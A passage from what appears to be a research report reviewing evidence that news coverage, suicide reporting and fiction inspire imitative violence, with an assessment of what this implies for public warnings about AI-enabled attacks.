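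When Jetter and Walker left the disasters out of their analysis, they found no relationship between coverage and later shootings. Once they allowed for the month and the other factors, the estimate was slightly below zero (−0.002). This agrees with Fox's result, so the two teams differ mainly over whether using the disasters uncovers an effect that ordinary comparisons miss. Ordinary comparisons would miss such a large effect only if something else offset it almost exactly. Jetter and Walker suggest that political tension or a crime wave might push shootings off the news while also making them more likely, but they offer no evidence that this happened on the necessary scale.

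### How well the disasters work as an instrument

An instrument has to change coverage noticeably, and economists usually want F, a statistic that measures how strongly it does so, to exceed 10. Here F was 14, but it fell to 8.2 when Jetter and Walker left out the four days with the most disaster deaths, so a good part of the instrument's strength came from four days out of about 1,200. The estimated effect fell only a little, to 0.74. Ending the sample before the 2016 election year reduced the share of shootings attributed to coverage from 55 to 32 percent.

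Jetter and Walker checked whether disasters affect shootings directly and found no sign that potential attackers avoid days with many disaster deaths. They also ran a placebo test and found, as expected, no connection between today's predicted coverage and last week's shootings.

Disasters could be linked to later attacks for reasons other than reduced coverage of earlier attacks. They also displace other stories, such as reports of other crimes or political conflict, and some of those might affect potential attackers. Deadly cold abroad might also coincide with unusual cold in the United States, when fewer people are out on the streets, and adjusting for the month would not fully account for that.

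*News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (Jetter and Walker, 2022) is a revised study that uses a different set of disasters and covers a longer period.

| | 2018 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2013 to June 2016 | 2006 to 2017 |
| Shootings counted | At least four people shot | At least four people killed |
| Disasters | Extreme temperatures and wildfires worldwide | Earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic activity in countries with at least 50,000 American emigrants |
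| Main result | Average coverage accounts for about 55 percent of shootings | One standard deviation more coverage raises shootings by about 73 percent of a standard deviation |
| Duration | 4 to 10 days | 3 to 4 weeks |

A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. In the 2022 version, the standard deviation of coverage was about 0.4 news segments a day. The two main results are in different units, so the rise from 55 to 73 does not mean the effect grew.

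The new disasters answer the objection about weather, because an earthquake in another country is unrelated to the temperature in Chicago. *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* also uses many more disasters, 158 spanning 950 days, so its result should depend less on a handful of extreme dates. But an earthquake still displaces other news besides shootings. Although both versions find that coverage increases shootings, the duration of the effect more than doubled between them, so the evidence that an effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its size or timing.

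### Coverage of terrorism

Terrorist groups have a more obvious reason than lone gunmen to respond to the news. They often attack to spread a message, frighten people and attract recruits, and a second attack may get more attention if reporters are already there. Early studies of the link between coverage and attacks had conflicting results. According to *The effect of media attention on terrorism* (Jetter, 2017), a 1992 study found no sign that coverage predicted attacks, while a 2007 study found that it did, but used only 87 monthly observations.

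Jetter's study covers 61,132 days on which a country suffered at least one attack, in 201 countries between 1970 and 2012. For each, he measured how much attention The New York Times gave the attack and counted further attacks in the same country over the next week. To isolate the effect of coverage, he used natural disasters in the United States as an instrument, since they take up space in the newspaper but have little to do with groups based elsewhere. An attack day was followed by an average of five attacks in the next week, and one additional article led to an estimated 1.4 more, with about three casualties. Jetter found no evidence that a lack of coverage merely delayed attacks, which suggests that coverage increased the total.

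An American disaster could affect foreign attacks in other ways, for instance by reducing American military operations that might provoke retaliation. The study's estimate was also smaller in an earlier version, *Blowing Things Up*, which put the increase at 11 to 15 percent per article. With an average of five attacks, that is 0.55 to 0.75 additional attacks, roughly half the published figure.

*The inadvertent consequences of al-Qaeda news coverage* (Jetter, 2019) applied the same approach to a single organisation. The average level of American coverage caused an estimated 0.2 to 0.3 al-Qaeda attacks a day over the following one to four weeks. An earlier version of the study, *Mediated Terrorism* (2017), gave a similar estimate of 1.2 to 2.3 attacks a week. Coverage also increased Google searches for terms that might indicate radicalisation, though Jetter warns that curiosity about al-Qaeda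 is hard to distinguish from sympathy.

The increase in attacks came mainly from types that are easy to plan and from attacks in Iraq. A group that already has fighters and weapons in a war zone can take advantage of publicity within days. The finding gives much less reason to expect publicity to quickly lead to attacks that need long preparation.

Jetter wrote or co-wrote all of these disaster studies. They cover different attackers and use different disasters, but a flaw in their shared approach would affect all of them.

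### Leaving out the attacker's name

Some critics want journalists to report mass shootings without making the attackers famous. Route Fifty's *Mass Shootings in America Are Spreading Like a Disease* (2017) describes a "Don't Name Them" approach, which keeps attackers anonymous, but suggests that audiences would probably not accept it. The magazine Mother Jones has proposed a milder version, in which journalists use the name sparingly, limit portraits and leave out photographs that might glorify the attacker. Many newsrooms already follow similar guidelines on suicide.

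These proposals assume that attackers want fame or that other people will identify with the attackers. Some attackers have said they wanted to be famous, but Jetter and Walker found little sign of this motive in the timing of attacks. Mass shootings were no less common on the days of the Super Bowl and the Olympics, which someone seeking publicity should avoid because other news predictably takes over. They were more common after the anniversaries of the deadliest past shootings. Murders in general did not rise with coverage of shootings, so the coverage did not seem to make people generally more violent. Jetter and Walker conclude that attackers copy a behaviour that is on the public's mind.

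The test of the fame motive is indirect, because an attacker who wants to be remembered for years might not check what else will be on television that night, and a few people who seek fame would hardly affect the totals. If Jetter and Walker are right, reducing the amount of coverage, as they recommend, would do more than leaving out the attacker's name. Their data can't be used to compare the two policies directly, because they measured how much time the programme gave to shootings and did not examine whether it named anyone.

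Withholding names might still matter over a longer period. Diouane and Silver cite a 2024 study of shooters who had modelled themselves on a particular predecessor. Nearly 80 percent attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. Making such role models harder to find might prevent attacks years later, long after the few weeks that most contagion studies examine.

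### What could apply to attacks that need skill

All these studies concern coverage of real attacks by people who mostly used weapons they had or could easily get. A warning about a possible AI-enabled attack, by contrast, reports no success and gives potential imitators nobody to identify with. A reader who wanted to act on it might also have to learn a great deal first.

The finding most likely to apply to AI-enabled attacks is that news can affect the timing of attacks by people who already have the motive and the means. It could apply to coverage of a real AI-enabled attack that others could repeat with ordinary tools, such as fraud using an artificial voice. It could also apply to an organised group that already has the specialists it needs and is choosing its next method.

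The short time frame of these studies is a poor fit for AI-enabled attacks. Diouane and Silver note that even mass shootings require planning, a target and weapons, and that the long delay between being inspired to attack and being able to may make them less prone to short-term contagion. The delay would be much longer for an attack that required laboratory work. Righetti counts someone as attempting an attack only after a month of effort, by which time most of the effects in these studies would have faded. If a news story inspired an attack that required skill, the attempt might come years later, when nobody could connect it to the story by comparing dates.

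The estimated effect sizes apply no better to warnings about AI-enabled attacks. Towers and colleagues estimate that each mass killing leads to 0.30 more, which lead to another 0.09, and so on, so contagion raises the total by about 43 percent. If a warning raised the rate of attempted attacks by the same percentage, defences would have to remove 30 percent of the risk to offset it. But mass killings happen every two weeks and each can bring new coverage, whereas Righetti assumes that science and engineering graduates attempt to start an epidemic only twice every 30 years. Contagion of the same strength would account for just 0.6 of an attempt in that time.

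The shooting studies could also underestimate the effect of a warning. People already know that a gun can kill a crowd, so coverage of a shooting can draw attention to the idea but can hardly introduce it. A warning about an unfamiliar kind of attack might give people a new idea, which they would still have after the coverage ended.

AI could make the evidence from shootings more relevant. If good AI coaching cut the preparation time for a difficult attack from a year to a few weeks, more people could act while a story was still in the news.

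## Suicide reporting and the effect of changing it

Researchers can measure media imitation much more precisely for suicide than for mass shootings, mainly because suicide is much more common. About 130 people a day died by suicide in the United States in the late 2010s, while mass killings happened about once every two weeks. Death records also give the date, place and method, so researchers can check whether deaths rose where a story ran and whether people died in the way it described. People have argued about imitation for more than two centuries, but scientific studies began only about 50 years ago (Pirkis, Blood and colleagues, 2018, *Suicide and the news and information media*).

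*The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), by the sociologist David Phillips, was one of the first studies of suicide reporting. It found that suicides in Britain and the United States rose immediately after newspapers publicised a suicide. More publicity led to a larger rise, and the rise was mostly confined to the area where the story ran. This pattern is known as the Werther effect, after a 1774 novel by Goethe that people blamed for a series of deaths. *Imitative Suicides* (1982), by Bollen and Phillips, found a similar rise after television news stories. The rise began only after the broadcasts and probably lasted no more than ten days.

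An economic crisis might increase both suicides and coverage of them, but it probably wouldn't produce a rise that starts just after a story and stays within one newspaper's area. The shooting studies have no evidence this strong. Towers and colleagues, for example, found no geographic pattern and did not measure coverage.

### Which stories are followed by more deaths

In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) found 31 such studies that met their criteria and pooled the 20 with the lowest risk of bias for their main results.

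| Coverage | Deaths counted | Change (95 percent range) | Studies | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | +13% (8 to 18%) | 14 | 28 days |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method reported | Suicides by the same method | +30% (18 to 44%) | 11 | 28 days |
| Any reporting on suicide | All suicides | +0.2% per extra article (−0.3 to 0.8%) | 5 | 1 day |

The effect was larger for entertainers (17 percent) than for other celebrities (8 percent), which fits the idea that people imitate someone they identify with. But results varied widely between studies, and studies that found little or no effect seem to be missing from the literature, so the 13 percent estimate may be too high. Three of the 14 studies were about the same actor, and leaving out two of them lowered it to 10 percent. All the studies compared deaths before and after coverage, which cannot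 prove that the coverage caused the change.

The estimated effect of general reporting is close to zero, but that estimate is for a single article. If 50 extra articles appeared and their effects compounded, the central estimate would imply a 10 percent rise in deaths, with a range from a 14 percent fall to a 49 percent rise. The studies also combined very different kinds of article, some of which may have reduced suicides.

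Warnings about AI misuse usually describe a danger rather than a particular person's act, so they resemble general stories about suicide more than news of a particular death. Phillips and Carstensen, in *Clustering of Teenage Suicides After Television News Stories About Suicide* (1986), examined 38 nationally televised stories from the 1970s. Teenage suicides increased more than adult suicides after the stories, and suicides rose as much after general features as after news of a particular death. This suggests that a story can have an effect even if it gives viewers no one to identify with, though this is one old study of a small number of broadcasts.

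Other reviews mostly count how many studies found an effect. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority support a causal link. In an earlier review, the sociologist Steven Stack found an apparent effect in only 36 percent of 55 studies. Such counts depend on which studies get published and how many were large enough to detect an effect, so the pooled estimates are better evidence.

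Most of this research covers only a few weeks after a story. Mestas and Arendt (*A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, 2024) looked for a slower effect in a century of Austrian reporting. Their results are consistent with poor reporting raising suicide rates over the long term, but they are cautious about the cause because so much else changed in that time.

### Whether detail adds deaths or changes the method

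People switching methods could explain the 30 percent rise in deaths by the method the celebrity used, but not the 13 percent rise in all suicides. Coverage of celebrity suicides therefore seems to add deaths. This does not show that reporting the method is responsible, because the total might have risen as much if no newspaper had said how the celebrity died.

*Final Exit*, a 1991 bestseller that recommended two suicide methods to people with terminal illnesses, offers a way to study the effect of describing methods without reporting a celebrity's suicide. A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) found that American deaths by one of the methods rose from 334 in 1990 to 437 in 1991, and deaths by the other from 3,143 to 3,314, but the total number of suicides did not change. In New York City, Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993), writing in the *New England Journal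 of Medicine*, found a substantial rise in one recommended method and no significant change in the overall suicide rate.

The totals are too imprecise to show displacement, though researchers often read these results that way. The two national increases add up to 274 deaths, less than 1 percent of the roughly 30,000 suicides a year in the United States at the time. Chance could easily change the total by that much from one year to the next, so all 274 deaths could have been additional without producing a noticeable rise.

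The effect on the total is easier to see when a new method becomes very common. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) covers three periods when this happened. The table shows the change in deaths per 100,000 people between the start and end of each period.

| Place and period | Sex | New method | All other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1919–1935 | Men | +7.4 | −0.9 | +6.5 |
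| | Women | +3.6 | +0.5 | +4.1 |
| England and Wales, 1975–1992 | Men | +3.7 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| | Women | +0.4 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| Taiwan, 1999–2006 | Men | +10.9 | +3.1 | +14.0 |
| | Women | +3.7 | +1.3 | +5.0 |

If men in England and Wales had simply switched methods, deaths by other methods would have fallen by as much as deaths by the new one rose. They fell by only about an eighth as much in the first period and a quarter as much in the second. But suicide rates change for many reasons. Taiwan's had been rising since 1992 and the country was in a recession, so deaths by other methods might have risen further without the new one. Thomas and colleagues use the fall in suicides in England and Wales after one of the methods became unavailable to assume that only about 30 percent of the deaths by new methods were additional.

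The same new method's effect on total suicides also varied by place. A trend analysis of East and Southeast Asia from 1995 to 2011 found that total suicides rose along with use of the method in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Japanese men seem to have partly switched to it from other methods. In Singapore and South Korea, its use was not linked to the total, though in South Korea its use increased only slightly. Displacement therefore seems to be partial, and its extent depends on the population.

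News coverage probably helped this method spread. Nearly all the survivors in one study had learned about it from the news, according to *News for life* (Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr, 2023). *Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) reports that earlier studies linked coverage of new methods to more deaths by those methods, but did not find this link for familiar methods unless a celebrity had used them. In Bostrom's terms, a report on an unfamiliar method creates an idea or data hazard, while a report on a celebrity who used a familiar one creates an attention hazard.

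### When newspapers changed their coverage

The best-known attempt to reduce imitation took place in Vienna, where subway suicides rose sharply from 1984 and newspapers covered them sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines for journalists and persuaded newspapers to stop reporting individual cases. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reports that subway suicides fell by 75 percent in the second half of that year and stayed low for five years. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, 1998) puts the fall at more than 80 percent when attempts are included.

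Such a sudden and lasting change is impressive, but the numbers are small. *Predictors of suicide and suicide attempt in subway stations* counts 185 suicides and 107 attempts on the Vienna subway between 1979 and 2009, or about nine incidents a year. The campaign also began at the peak of an unusual rise, which might have ended anyway. Arendt and colleagues point out that nobody systematically measured how much the coverage changed. Figures for the subway alone also cannot show whether some people died elsewhere instead.

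A later nationwide study, which would have counted such deaths, estimated that the guidelines prevented 81 suicides a year, with a 95 percent range of 13 to 149. The fall was clearest in regions where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. This is better evidence that changing the coverage saved lives than the subway figures are.

Evidence from other countries is weaker. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, the share of stories that left out the method rose by about a third. Stories also gave more accurate information about suicide and were less likely to reduce it to a single cause. The review found no clear change in sensational headlines, photographs or the prominence of stories. Only three of the studies, one from Austria and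 two from Canada, measured deaths. Together they suggest a 3 percent fall in deaths, with a range from a 16 percent fall to an 11 percent rise.

Scotti Requena and colleagues think the difference between the countries may come from how the guidelines were introduced. Austrian researchers worked closely with newspapers, while some Canadian journalists opposed the guidelines.

Arendt and colleagues ran a more direct test by training journalists in 22 German newsrooms in 2019. Before the training, harmful stories (those that gave the method or location) were becoming more common. Their number fell by about half after each of two rounds of training, but it fell just as much in newsrooms that had declined to take part, so something other than the training may have caused the fall.

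The researchers also compared suicides in the five German states that had participating local newspapers with suicides in the other 11, and tentatively estimated that the training had saved 17 lives in a year. But 17 is the gap between the two groups of states in the twelfth month alone. The same estimates add up to about 42 over all 12 months. Most of the underlying estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the COVID-19 pandemic began just as the year ended.

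### Stories about people who recovered

Guidelines increasingly encourage some kinds of stories as well as discouraging others. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after stories about people who got through a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is talked out of suicide.

Researchers can test the benefits of hopeful stories in controlled trials, unlike the Werther effect, because showing people a hopeful story is unlikely to harm them. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined six trials with 569 vulnerable people. Those who saw a story of recovery had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards than those who saw something unrelated, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The trials followed people for no more than four weeks. Four trials found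 no clear effect on willingness to seek help. These results do not show that the stories prevent deaths, since most people who have suicidal thoughts do not act on them.

The best evidence on deaths comes from a study of a 2017 song by the American rapper Logic about a man who calls a suicide prevention helpline and recovers. The song's title was the phone number of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988). Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in the *BMJ*, studied the 34 days when the song received the most attention. In that period, the helpline received 9,915 more calls than expected (6.9 percent), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5 percent).

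The increase in calls is convincing. The fall in suicides is less certain, because its 95 percent range runs from 36 to 453 fewer suicides and the result lost statistical significance when the researchers added two shorter periods of attention. They did allow for other events, including celebrity deaths and the television series *13 Reasons Why*, which came out four weeks before the song. Stories like this are also rare in the news. Only 3.4 percent of the 4,015 German articles that Arendt and colleagues read described someone who had overcome a suicidal crisis.

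### What could apply to warnings about AI misuse

Research on suicide suggests that how a story presents an act matters, as well as how much coverage the act gets. Stories are more dangerous when they are about someone readers admire or explain an unfamiliar method, and may be protective when they show an alternative to suicide. For AI misuse, this would favour reports that leave out the method and do not make the attacker seem impressive. The closest equivalent to a recovery story might be an account of someone who gave up a planned attack, but none of these trials tested anything like that.

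The sizes of the effects are much harder to apply to AI-enabled attacks, because suicide is usually an act of despair that requires little skill, whereas a difficult attack takes long preparation and probably has a different motive. If a warning did raise the attempt rate by 13 percent for a month, as a celebrity's death seems to do for suicide, the average increase over a year would be about 1 percent, and defences would have to cut that year's risk by only about 1 percent to offset it.

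The audiences are also very different. About 4 percent of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, according to a survey that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite, so a news story with a million adult readers would reach about 40,000 of them. At the attempt rate Righetti estimates, those million readers would probably include no one about to try to start an epidemic. A technical report has fewer readers, but a larger share of them could use what it contains.

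Leaving out detail also does more harm in a warning about AI than in a report of a suicide. Newspaper readers do not need to know how someone died in order to recognise a friend in trouble or call a helpline, so newspapers can follow suicide guidelines and leave out the method with almost no loss. But a company that has to fix a weakness in its chatbot often needs to know exactly what the tester did.

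## Films, television and novels as models for attacks

Films and novels can describe attacks that nobody has carried out, as can published threat models. In that respect, fiction is a closer match for warnings about AI misuse than news coverage of shootings and suicides, which mostly describes real events. Fiction can also alarm people who plan defences, as the novel *The Cobra Event* alarmed President Bill Clinton, but most researchers have asked whether fiction leads to violence.

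### *The Birth of a Nation* and the Ku Klux Klan

D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* came out in 1915. Its heroes belong to the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist group that had broken up in the 1870s, and it portrays Black men as predators. About 10 million Americans saw it within two years, equivalent to roughly a fifth of the white adult population.

*The Birth of a Nation* needed special projectors and a live orchestra, so touring companies took it from town to town for nearly five years. It reached 621 counties, on dates that depended mainly on each county's size, theatres and distance from big cities. In a paper named after the film, Ang (2023) used this schedule as a natural experiment. He compared lynchings and race riots in each county before and after the film arrived, controlling for other events in the same state that week.

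Lynchings were about four times as likely as usual in the month after the film's arrival, and riots rose by a similar proportion. These estimates rest on very few events. Only 15 of the 621 counties had a lynching or a riot in the following year, and the estimate for the first month amounts to three or four additional lynchings across all the counties. By the standard test, chance alone would produce a rise this large about 6 percent of the time for lynchings and about 30 percent for riots. Ang also gave the counties random arrival dates 500 times, and only two trials produced a bigger jump in lynchings. He found little sign of extra violence after screenings of *Mickey*, a 1918 comedy that sold even more tickets.

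The counties where violence followed the film had more racial violence before it and were more likely to be in the former Confederacy. Ang takes this as a hint that the film helped existing racists act together.

Ang's other main result is that the film helped the Klan to spread. The Klan did not exist when the film opened. William Simmons, a preacher, refounded it in November 1915, a week before the Atlanta premiere, and advertised for members next to the film's showtimes. Ang used whether a county already had a theatre in 1914 as an instrumental variable for whether the film was screened there. He estimates that a screening raised the chance of a local Klan chapter by 1930 by 66 percentage points, and that the film brought in about a million members. Two checks support the instrument. In Kansas, where the governor had banned the film, counties with early theatres were no more likely to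 get a chapter. Elsewhere, theatres that opened after 1918, when the tour was nearly over, did not predict chapters either.

In *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, Kaestner (2023) calls this analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid rise and fall. The timing partly supports his objection. Ang's data include only five chapters founded before the end of 1919, and membership grew rapidly after the Klan set up a recruitment department in June 1920, years after many audiences had seen the film. Towns with early theatres may also have suited the recruiters for reasons unrelated to the film. The 66-point estimate is about twice the raw difference between counties that showed the film (56 percent had a chapter) and those that did not (25 percent). Ang attributes the gap between the estimate and the raw difference partly to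 screenings missing from his data and partly to distributors' preference for wealthy areas, where the Klan recruited less well.

The original Klan never burned crosses and had no standard uniform. The novel on which the film was based borrowed the burning cross from Scottish tradition, and white robes became standard only after the film. When Simmons refounded the group, he burned a cross, the first recorded case in the United States. This is the best evidence of imitation, because it is hard to think of a source for the practice other than the novel or the film. But Simmons might have refounded the Klan without the film, since a recent lynching in Georgia had also inspired him.

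### Violent films and assaults on the same day

Violent films seem to reduce violent crime while they are showing. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2008) compared American police records of assaults from 1995 to 2004 with the size of cinema audiences. The audience for strongly violent films was close to zero on some weekends and as high as 12 million on others. For every million people who watched a strongly violent film, assaults fell by 1.3 percent that evening and by 1.9 percent between midnight and 6 a.m. Mildly violent films had similar effects, while non-violent films had no clear effect. Violent films prevented an estimated 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

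Dahl and DellaVigna call the evening effect "voluntary incapacitation", because someone in a cinema cannot be fighting in a bar. Cinemas also rarely serve alcohol, which may explain why the reduction continued after the film had finished. A reduction this large would require potential offenders to be six to eight times as common in these audiences as in the population. Household spending diaries suggest that single young men were about three times as common. Dahl and DellaVigna find the higher ratio plausible because the more aggressive young men probably choose the more violent films.

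In laboratory experiments, by contrast, people usually become more aggressive after watching violent clips. These experiments compare watching a violent film with watching a harmless one, while the cinema study compares it with whatever the audience would otherwise have done that night. So a violent film could make viewers more aggressive than a comedy would but less dangerous than if they had spent the evening drinking. The effect may also be brief. In an experiment at a Belgian juvenile detention centre, residents who watched violent films on five consecutive days were more aggressive in the evenings but not by noon the next day.

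Ang's result and Dahl and DellaVigna's can both be right, because they concern different acts over different periods. Dahl and DellaVigna found no effect on assaults up to three weeks after a film and could not test for later effects, while the Klan took years to grow. The audiences they studied had also grown up with screen violence, so one more film would have changed little. *The Birth of a Nation* was new to its viewers, and it gave them an enemy and an organisation they could soon join.

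A count of assaults would also miss the kind of imitation that matters most for rare attacks, since a film could give one capable person an idea even if it reduced violence overall. Dahl and DellaVigna estimate that the thriller *Hannibal* prevented 1,056 assaults on its opening weekend, or 5.2 percent, which implies a normal total of about 20,000. If the film had also inspired ten people to attack someone, those attacks would have been too few to detect in the figures.

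### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama series about the suicide of a 17-year-old girl, on 31 March 2017. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2019) estimated the series' effect on suicides in the United States by comparing monthly deaths with a forecast based on earlier years. In a statement from Carnegie Mellon University, Greenhouse said there were about 195 more suicides than forecast in 2017 among Americans aged 10 to 17. The increase was clear only among boys.

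Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, found this odd, because people usually imitate someone like themselves and the central character is a girl. He also noted that youth suicide had been rising since 2008 and had jumped 20 percent among young men aged 15 to 19 between 2016 and 2017. After removing the long-term trend from the same data, he still found a rise among boys in April, but he found an equally large one in March, before the series came out, and no effect in later months. Among girls he found a small rise only in April, which could have been chance.

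Bridge and colleagues replied in *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* (2020) that their forecast had already accounted for the trend and the seasons. They added that Netflix had been showing trailers to young people throughout March, and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. Romer objected in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that the trailer explanation would require advertisements to be about as harmful as the series itself, and that no contagion researcher would propose this.

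Other work leaves open the possibility of an effect. In *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (2021), Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues found only two studies of fiction and suicide deaths without serious methodological problems. Both were about *13 Reasons Why*, one in the United States and one in Canada. Together they suggest an 18 percent rise in suicide deaths among young people (range 9 to 27 percent) when the month of the trailers is treated separately. However, the reviewers included people who had worked on each of the two studies, and they found signs that studies with less striking results had gone unpublished.

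*13 Reasons Why* was released to everyone at once, in a year when suicides were already rising, so no adjustment can fully separate its effect from that of everything else that changed that spring. Ang, by contrast, could compare hundreds of counties that received a film at different times.

Its effects probably also differed between viewers. Romer describes a survey he worked on about the second season. Vulnerable people who watched to the end felt less suicidal afterwards than those who had not watched, while vulnerable people who stopped partway did worse. These viewers chose whether to continue, so the difference may partly reflect how they already felt. If the series helped some people and harmed others, a national total would show only the net effect.

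### Bomb threats after *The Doomsday Flight*

Unlike population studies, case reports can show what an individual took from a story. One of the best-known examples is *The Doomsday Flight*, a television film written by Rod Serling that NBC broadcast in 1966. In it, a disturbed mechanic plants a bomb on an airliner. Pearson, in *The Twilight Zone's Rod Serling Accidentally Inspired Real Bomb Threats*, quotes the author Marc Scott Zicree, who counted eight similar threats against five airlines in six days.

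The timing makes it likely that the film prompted some of these calls, but how likely depends on how many threats the airlines normally received. If together they usually received one a week, eight in six days would be extraordinary. If they usually received one a day, they would get eight or more in six days about a quarter of the time by chance. Some of the callers might well have done nothing without the film, because a telephone threat can be made on impulse, with no skill, equipment or preparation. For the same reason, the calls are weak evidence of whether a film could lead someone to build a bomb.

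A case from 1971 followed the film's plot more closely. An extortionist told the Australian airline Qantas that a bomb on a flight to Hong Kong would explode if the aircraft descended too far, according to SlashFilm's *The Twilight Zone's Rod Serling Wrote 'Speed On An Airplane'*. He had left a similar device for the authorities to examine. The airline paid $550,000, but there was no bomb on board. The threat was so unusual that the film was very probably its source. Even without the film, though, a man willing to go to such trouble for money might have found another way to get it.

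The Qantas threat also came about five years after the first broadcast, far outside the two weeks or so that most studies of mass shootings examine. That summer the US Federal Aviation Administration asked 500 television stations to stop showing the film, as SlashFilm's *How The Twilight Zone's Rod Serling Accidentally Started A Bomb Threat Epidemic* recounts. The agency feared that "some unstable individual" would imitate the story, but it had no power over what stations broadcast.

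### Ricin and *Breaking Bad*

The poison ricin features in the plot of the American television drama *Breaking Bad*. At least two men who later tried to obtain ricin said their interest came from the series.

A computer programmer from Liverpool tried to buy ricin online from an undercover FBI agent. The court heard that he had first learned of the poison from *Breaking Bad*, according to the BBC's *Breaking Bad fan jailed over Dark Web ricin plot*, and the judge jailed him for eight years. CTV News reported that he said he had been curious, and that the judge found no evidence that he planned to poison anyone.

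The evidence that fiction supplied the idea is fairly strong here, although it depends on the defendant's word. A man accused of seeking a chemical weapon has good reason to blame a television programme, because curiosity seems less culpable than intent to harm. If his account is true, the series led him to make an illegal purchase that he probably would not have made otherwise, but there is no sign that it made him want to kill.

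The other man had a doctorate in biomedical engineering and had been a research director at a biotech company. Endpoints News' *Inspired by Breaking Bad to make ricin, ex-biotech exec sentenced* reports that he said the series inspired him to try to make the poison. He received probation and home confinement for obstructing the investigation. Again, the main evidence of the series' influence is his own explanation, and he had misled investigators. His conviction did not establish what he meant to do with the poison, so the case cannot show whether he would have caused harm with or without the series.

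Given his doctorate, he probably already knew that biological attacks were possible, and he could easily have read about ricin elsewhere, but by his account a drama made him act. In Bostrom's terms, the drama would be an attention hazard, because it drew his attention to an idea he probably already had.

A British attempted murder trial shows how loosely people use such labels. The defendant was accused of trying to poison her mother, and the trial became known as the "Breaking Bad" case, according to her barrister's firm, Garden Court Chambers. The poison was different from the one in the series, and the court acquitted her of attempted murder. The nickname came from a resemblance to the plot, which is not evidence that the series influenced anyone.

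### Why case reports overstate the influence of fiction

Copycat cases reach the public when somebody notices a likeness between a crime and a programme, but a popular programme will resemble some crimes by accident. Suppose that one adult in ten has watched a series about poisoning and that the series has no effect. Among 100 poisoners, about ten will have seen it, and newspapers could report each one as a copycat. To detect an influence, a researcher would have to show that poisoners were more likely to have watched the series than similar people who poisoned nobody. Even that would not prove the series had influenced them, because people already interested in poison may be more likely to watch it.

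Lists of copycat crimes can also miss real copies. The Forensic Panel, a forensic consultancy, notes that a copied crime may differ from its model in place, timing and circumstances. An offender who borrows one useful idea from a thriller and never mentions it will not appear on such a list. The known cases therefore can't be used to estimate how common such copying is, and they overrepresent offenders who copied something conspicuous or talked about it.

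Surette tried to get around this problem by asking offenders directly. In *Self-Reported Copycat Crime* (2002), about a quarter of the serious juvenile offenders surveyed said they had attempted a copycat crime. *Estimating The Prevalence of Copycat Crime* combined ten such estimates, made over 50 years with just under 1,500 offenders and people at risk of offending, and also arrived at about one in four, though the estimates varied considerably between studies. According to the University of Central Florida, Surette's survey of 574 inmates at a jail in Orlando was anonymous, so the inmates had less reason to please the researcher or help their own cases.

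Anonymous answers can still be inaccurate. Some respondents may blame the media for their own choices, others may enjoy comparing themselves to a film character, and many will have forgotten where an idea came from. The question also covers a respondent's whole life, so many inmates could have copied a crime at some point even if few crimes were copies. Most of the Orlando inmates had long arrest records. If each had committed 20 crimes and a quarter of the inmates had copied one, only one crime in 80 would be a copy. A respondent who remembers copying a robbery also may not know whether he would have robbed someone anyway.

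The surveys also mostly cover people with criminal histories. According to the university's summary, the closest researchers come to agreement is that media influence is concentrated in that group. Someone with a clean record and laboratory training might respond quite differently.

### Supplying a script or a motive

Fiction can evidently supply an idea, a costume or a plan. The Klan's burning crosses are the clearest example, and the Qantas extortion is nearly as convincing. There is much less evidence that fiction can lead someone with no wish to attack anyone to plan an attack. The closest evidence is Ang's finding that *The Birth of a Nation* increased support for the Klan in many kinds of county, including those without a history of racial violence. But joining a popular movement is a far smaller step than planning a killing, and the lynchings that followed the film tended to happen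 where there had been such violence before.

Most of what these people copied was also easy to do. Burning a cross, telephoning an airline and placing an order online take little time, so a viewer can act while the story is still exciting. Someone planning an attack that needs months of laboratory work would have to stay interested long after the film ended, and none of these cases shows a story keeping anyone interested for that long.

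A plan borrowed from fiction may often be worse than the one the attacker would have made alone. Screenwriters choose a method because it is dramatic and don't need to check that it works. The programmer who wanted the poison from his favourite series unknowingly ordered it from the FBI. A published threat model offers less of this accidental protection because it is meant to describe attacks that could succeed.

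## Terrorist interest in biological weapons after public warnings

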